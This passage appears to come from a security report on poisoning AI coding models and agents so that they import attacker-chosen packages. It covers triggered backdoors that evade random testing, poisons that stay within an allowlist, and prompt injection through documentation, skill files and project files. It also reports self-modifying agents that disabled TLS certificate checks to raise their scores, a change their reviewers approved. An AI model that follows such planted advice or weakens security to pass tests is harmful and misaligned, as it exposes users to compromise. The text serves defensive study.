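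A trigger makes this problem much worse. Suppose a model uses the attacker's package in 98% of responses when the trigger is present and never without it, and the trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary prompts. A random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of containing no trigger. The model's overall rate is about 0.01%, so the bound of 0.1% is correct, but an attacker who knows the trigger can get the package nearly every time.

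In the marker experiment, the researchers know the trigger and can test 3,000 prompts that contain it. A developer who suspects that somebody has poisoned a model doesn't know the trigger, so a clean result is good evidence against a general preference for the package but almost no evidence against one that appears only with the trigger.

### Poisons that use only approved packages

An attacker who knows about the allowlist can try to teach the model something that the list permits.

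| What the model learns | Why the list permits it | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| To favour one approved package over another | Both packages are approved | Library counts compared with those of a cleanly trained model |
| To use an approved package insecurely | The list doesn't control how code uses a package | Security tests for that particular mistake |
| To copy code instead of importing a package | The copied code has no package name | Comparison with a trusted reference solution |

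Favouring one approved package over another is harmless if both are sound, but dangerous if the attacker knows of a flaw in the favoured package or expects to take it over later. Models choose packages so consistently that a large shift should be easy to see. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) asked models to complete an import line for a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-V3 chose `sklearn` in all 100 trials. GPT-4o chose it in 89 and in another nine wrote `scikit-learn`, the package's name, which doesn't work in an import line. The trials used a setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer each time, so they were close to repeats of one answer, but settings that allow more variety made little difference.

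If a model chose `sklearn` 100 times out of 100 before training and 90 times out of 100 afterwards, chance alone would rarely produce so large a change (p ≈ 0.002 by Fisher's exact test). But training on clean tasks can shift preferences too, so the developer should also compare the model with one trained on clean tasks. If the training data is suspect, the nearest substitute is a model trained only on tasks that a trusted person has reviewed.

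The best evidence on insecure use comes from agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested three such agents. After each round of coding tasks, the agent changes itself to improve its score, without changing its underlying model. In the poisoned tasks, a program could pass only if it stopped checking the certificate that proves a web server's identity. Without this check, someone on the network can impersonate the server. Python's standard library can turn the check off, so even a strict allowlist would permit it.

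Roesner and Kohno then gave the agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which the servers had valid certificates. After both poisoned runs, an agent called Hyperagents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, turned the certificate check off in all 30 solutions. It never did so after clean runs. A second agent, SICA, gave the same result with two models. Three language-model reviewers inside SICA approved the change because it improved the score. Both agents also usually left the check off when fetching a web address was only a small part of a larger program.

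The third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, was harder to poison. Its instructions discourage changes that suit only particular tasks. The attack worked only after Roesner and Kohno altered those instructions, and then with only one of three models. They had dropped several other vulnerabilities after early trials, so the successes don't show how often a random attempt would work. But they later had at least partial success with unsafe loading of YAML files, which a program can do with the approved package `PyYAML`.

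These agents changed their instructions and tools, not the model's weights, so they provide indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. GRPO creates a similar pressure, though, because it also reinforces whatever passes the tests.

Security tests have to target the specific mistake. Roesner and Kohno continued improving a poisoned version of the Darwin Gödel Machine on other tasks. After clean tasks, 28 of 30 solutions were still insecure, and after a general security benchmark with one certificate task added, 27 were. Tasks designed to penalise this mistake reduced the number to 8.

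In reinforcement learning, a developer could add a test server with a bad certificate and require the program to refuse it. A poisoned task that rewards accepting bad certificates would then be impossible to pass, so the model would learn nothing from it. The developer could also run code scanners, but these don't replace an allowlist. Ye and colleagues ran three scanners on programs DeepSeek-V3 wrote with poisoned documentation. After correction for multiple comparisons, the scanner results did not differ significantly from those for programs written with clean documentation, although some of the poisoned programs imported an attacker's package.

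Copied code is the hardest of the three to connect to published evidence, because nobody seems to have tested whether poisoned tasks can teach a model to copy code. A model could paste in part of a library instead of importing it, and the copy might contain a flaw that the approved release has fixed. An import check would miss the copy. The reference solution for the headings task has six lines of code, so a 400-line solution that contains its own page parser would stand out in a comparison. A short copied function would be harder to spot, but searching for matching code in known packages might help.

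Researchers could also study all three with harmless markers, for example by teaching a model to add an unnecessary but safe option whenever it calls an approved function.

### When a deployed model reads bad advice

An allowlist used only in training can at best keep the model from learning bad habits. After release, the model reads documentation, project files and instructions that its developer never saw. It can follow a package recommendation in any of them, even if it hadn't learned the package's name beforehand.

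Ye and colleagues tested models by adding poisoned documents to a database the models consulted while writing code. They assumed that nobody had tampered with the models' training. When the documents recommended a fake alternative to Matplotlib, GPT-4o-mini imported it in 67.7% of responses, GPT-4o in 9.7% and GPT-4-Turbo in 3.2%. The paper's headline figure of over 50% for popular Python libraries therefore applies only to certain models and package names.

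An attack using a misspelling of `requests` never succeeded on five of the six main models, but all six imported a package called `malware_seaborn`, at rates from 20% to 53%. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and some of the percentages appear to come from as few as 8 or 15 questions. The attack's success rate began to rise once poisoned documents made up 3% of the documents about the library, or 0.01% of the whole database.

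In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instead changed skills, the reusable instruction files that a coding agent loads for many tasks. They tested five open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. On the main set of prompts, the models named the attacker's package in 35% to 100% of responses, and the largest model had the highest rate. On two sets of questions from Stack Overflow, the rates were 21% to 72%.

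The rate fell to 0% when the skill left out the package name or obscured it heavily. A check that compares names in skill files with the allowlist could therefore catch some attacks, although attacks that disguised the name less heavily still worked. Three simple scanners either passed the malicious skills or rated them low risk, and only one of four scanners based on language models or agents caught them. A tool that ran the skills in a sandbox caught them all, but Liu and colleagues then adapted the attack to avoid it. They didn't test commercial agents or follow the attack through to installation.

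*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested commercial agents and real installations. Each of nine combinations of agent software and model had to set up small projects whose files contained bad instructions. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything.

| Bad instruction | Caught before installation | What an allowlist enforced at installation would do |
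|---|---|---|
| An error message suggests an unrelated package | 90 of 90 | Block it |
| A project's dependency file misspells a package name | 270 of 270 | Block it |
| The instructions use a plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 | Block it |
| The instructions add an untrusted registry on the same machine | 17 of 90 | Block it if the installer can reach only the approved mirror |
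| The project pins a version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | Block it if the list doesn't include that version |

The agents refused packages suggested in error messages because those packages were not in the project's own list. But they trusted the project files themselves much more.

The result also depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted registry in all 10 runs with Claude Code and in 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. Training can't determine the result in advance, because the same model may be used with either tool.

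Security prompts helped only with the problems they mentioned. Prompts about package sources raised detection of a hidden registry from 0% to as much as 93%, but had no effect on vulnerable versions. Giving the model information about valid packages may not be enough either. *PackMonitor*, by Liu and colleagues, cites older results in which this reduced one model's rate of invented packages only from 16.1% to 12.2%.

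A developer could include bad recommendations in some training tasks so that agents practise ignoring them. Nobody seems to have tested this with an allowlist, and it might also teach the model to distrust good documentation. Whoever runs the deployed agent can instead enforce an allowlist on it. Ye and colleagues think this could be effective but warn that it could make models rely even more on a few popular libraries.

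The pre-install check in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* is a looser alternative that examines a package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities before the install command runs. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks it was designed for. It missed the one that used an error message, because the package the message suggested exists on PyPI.
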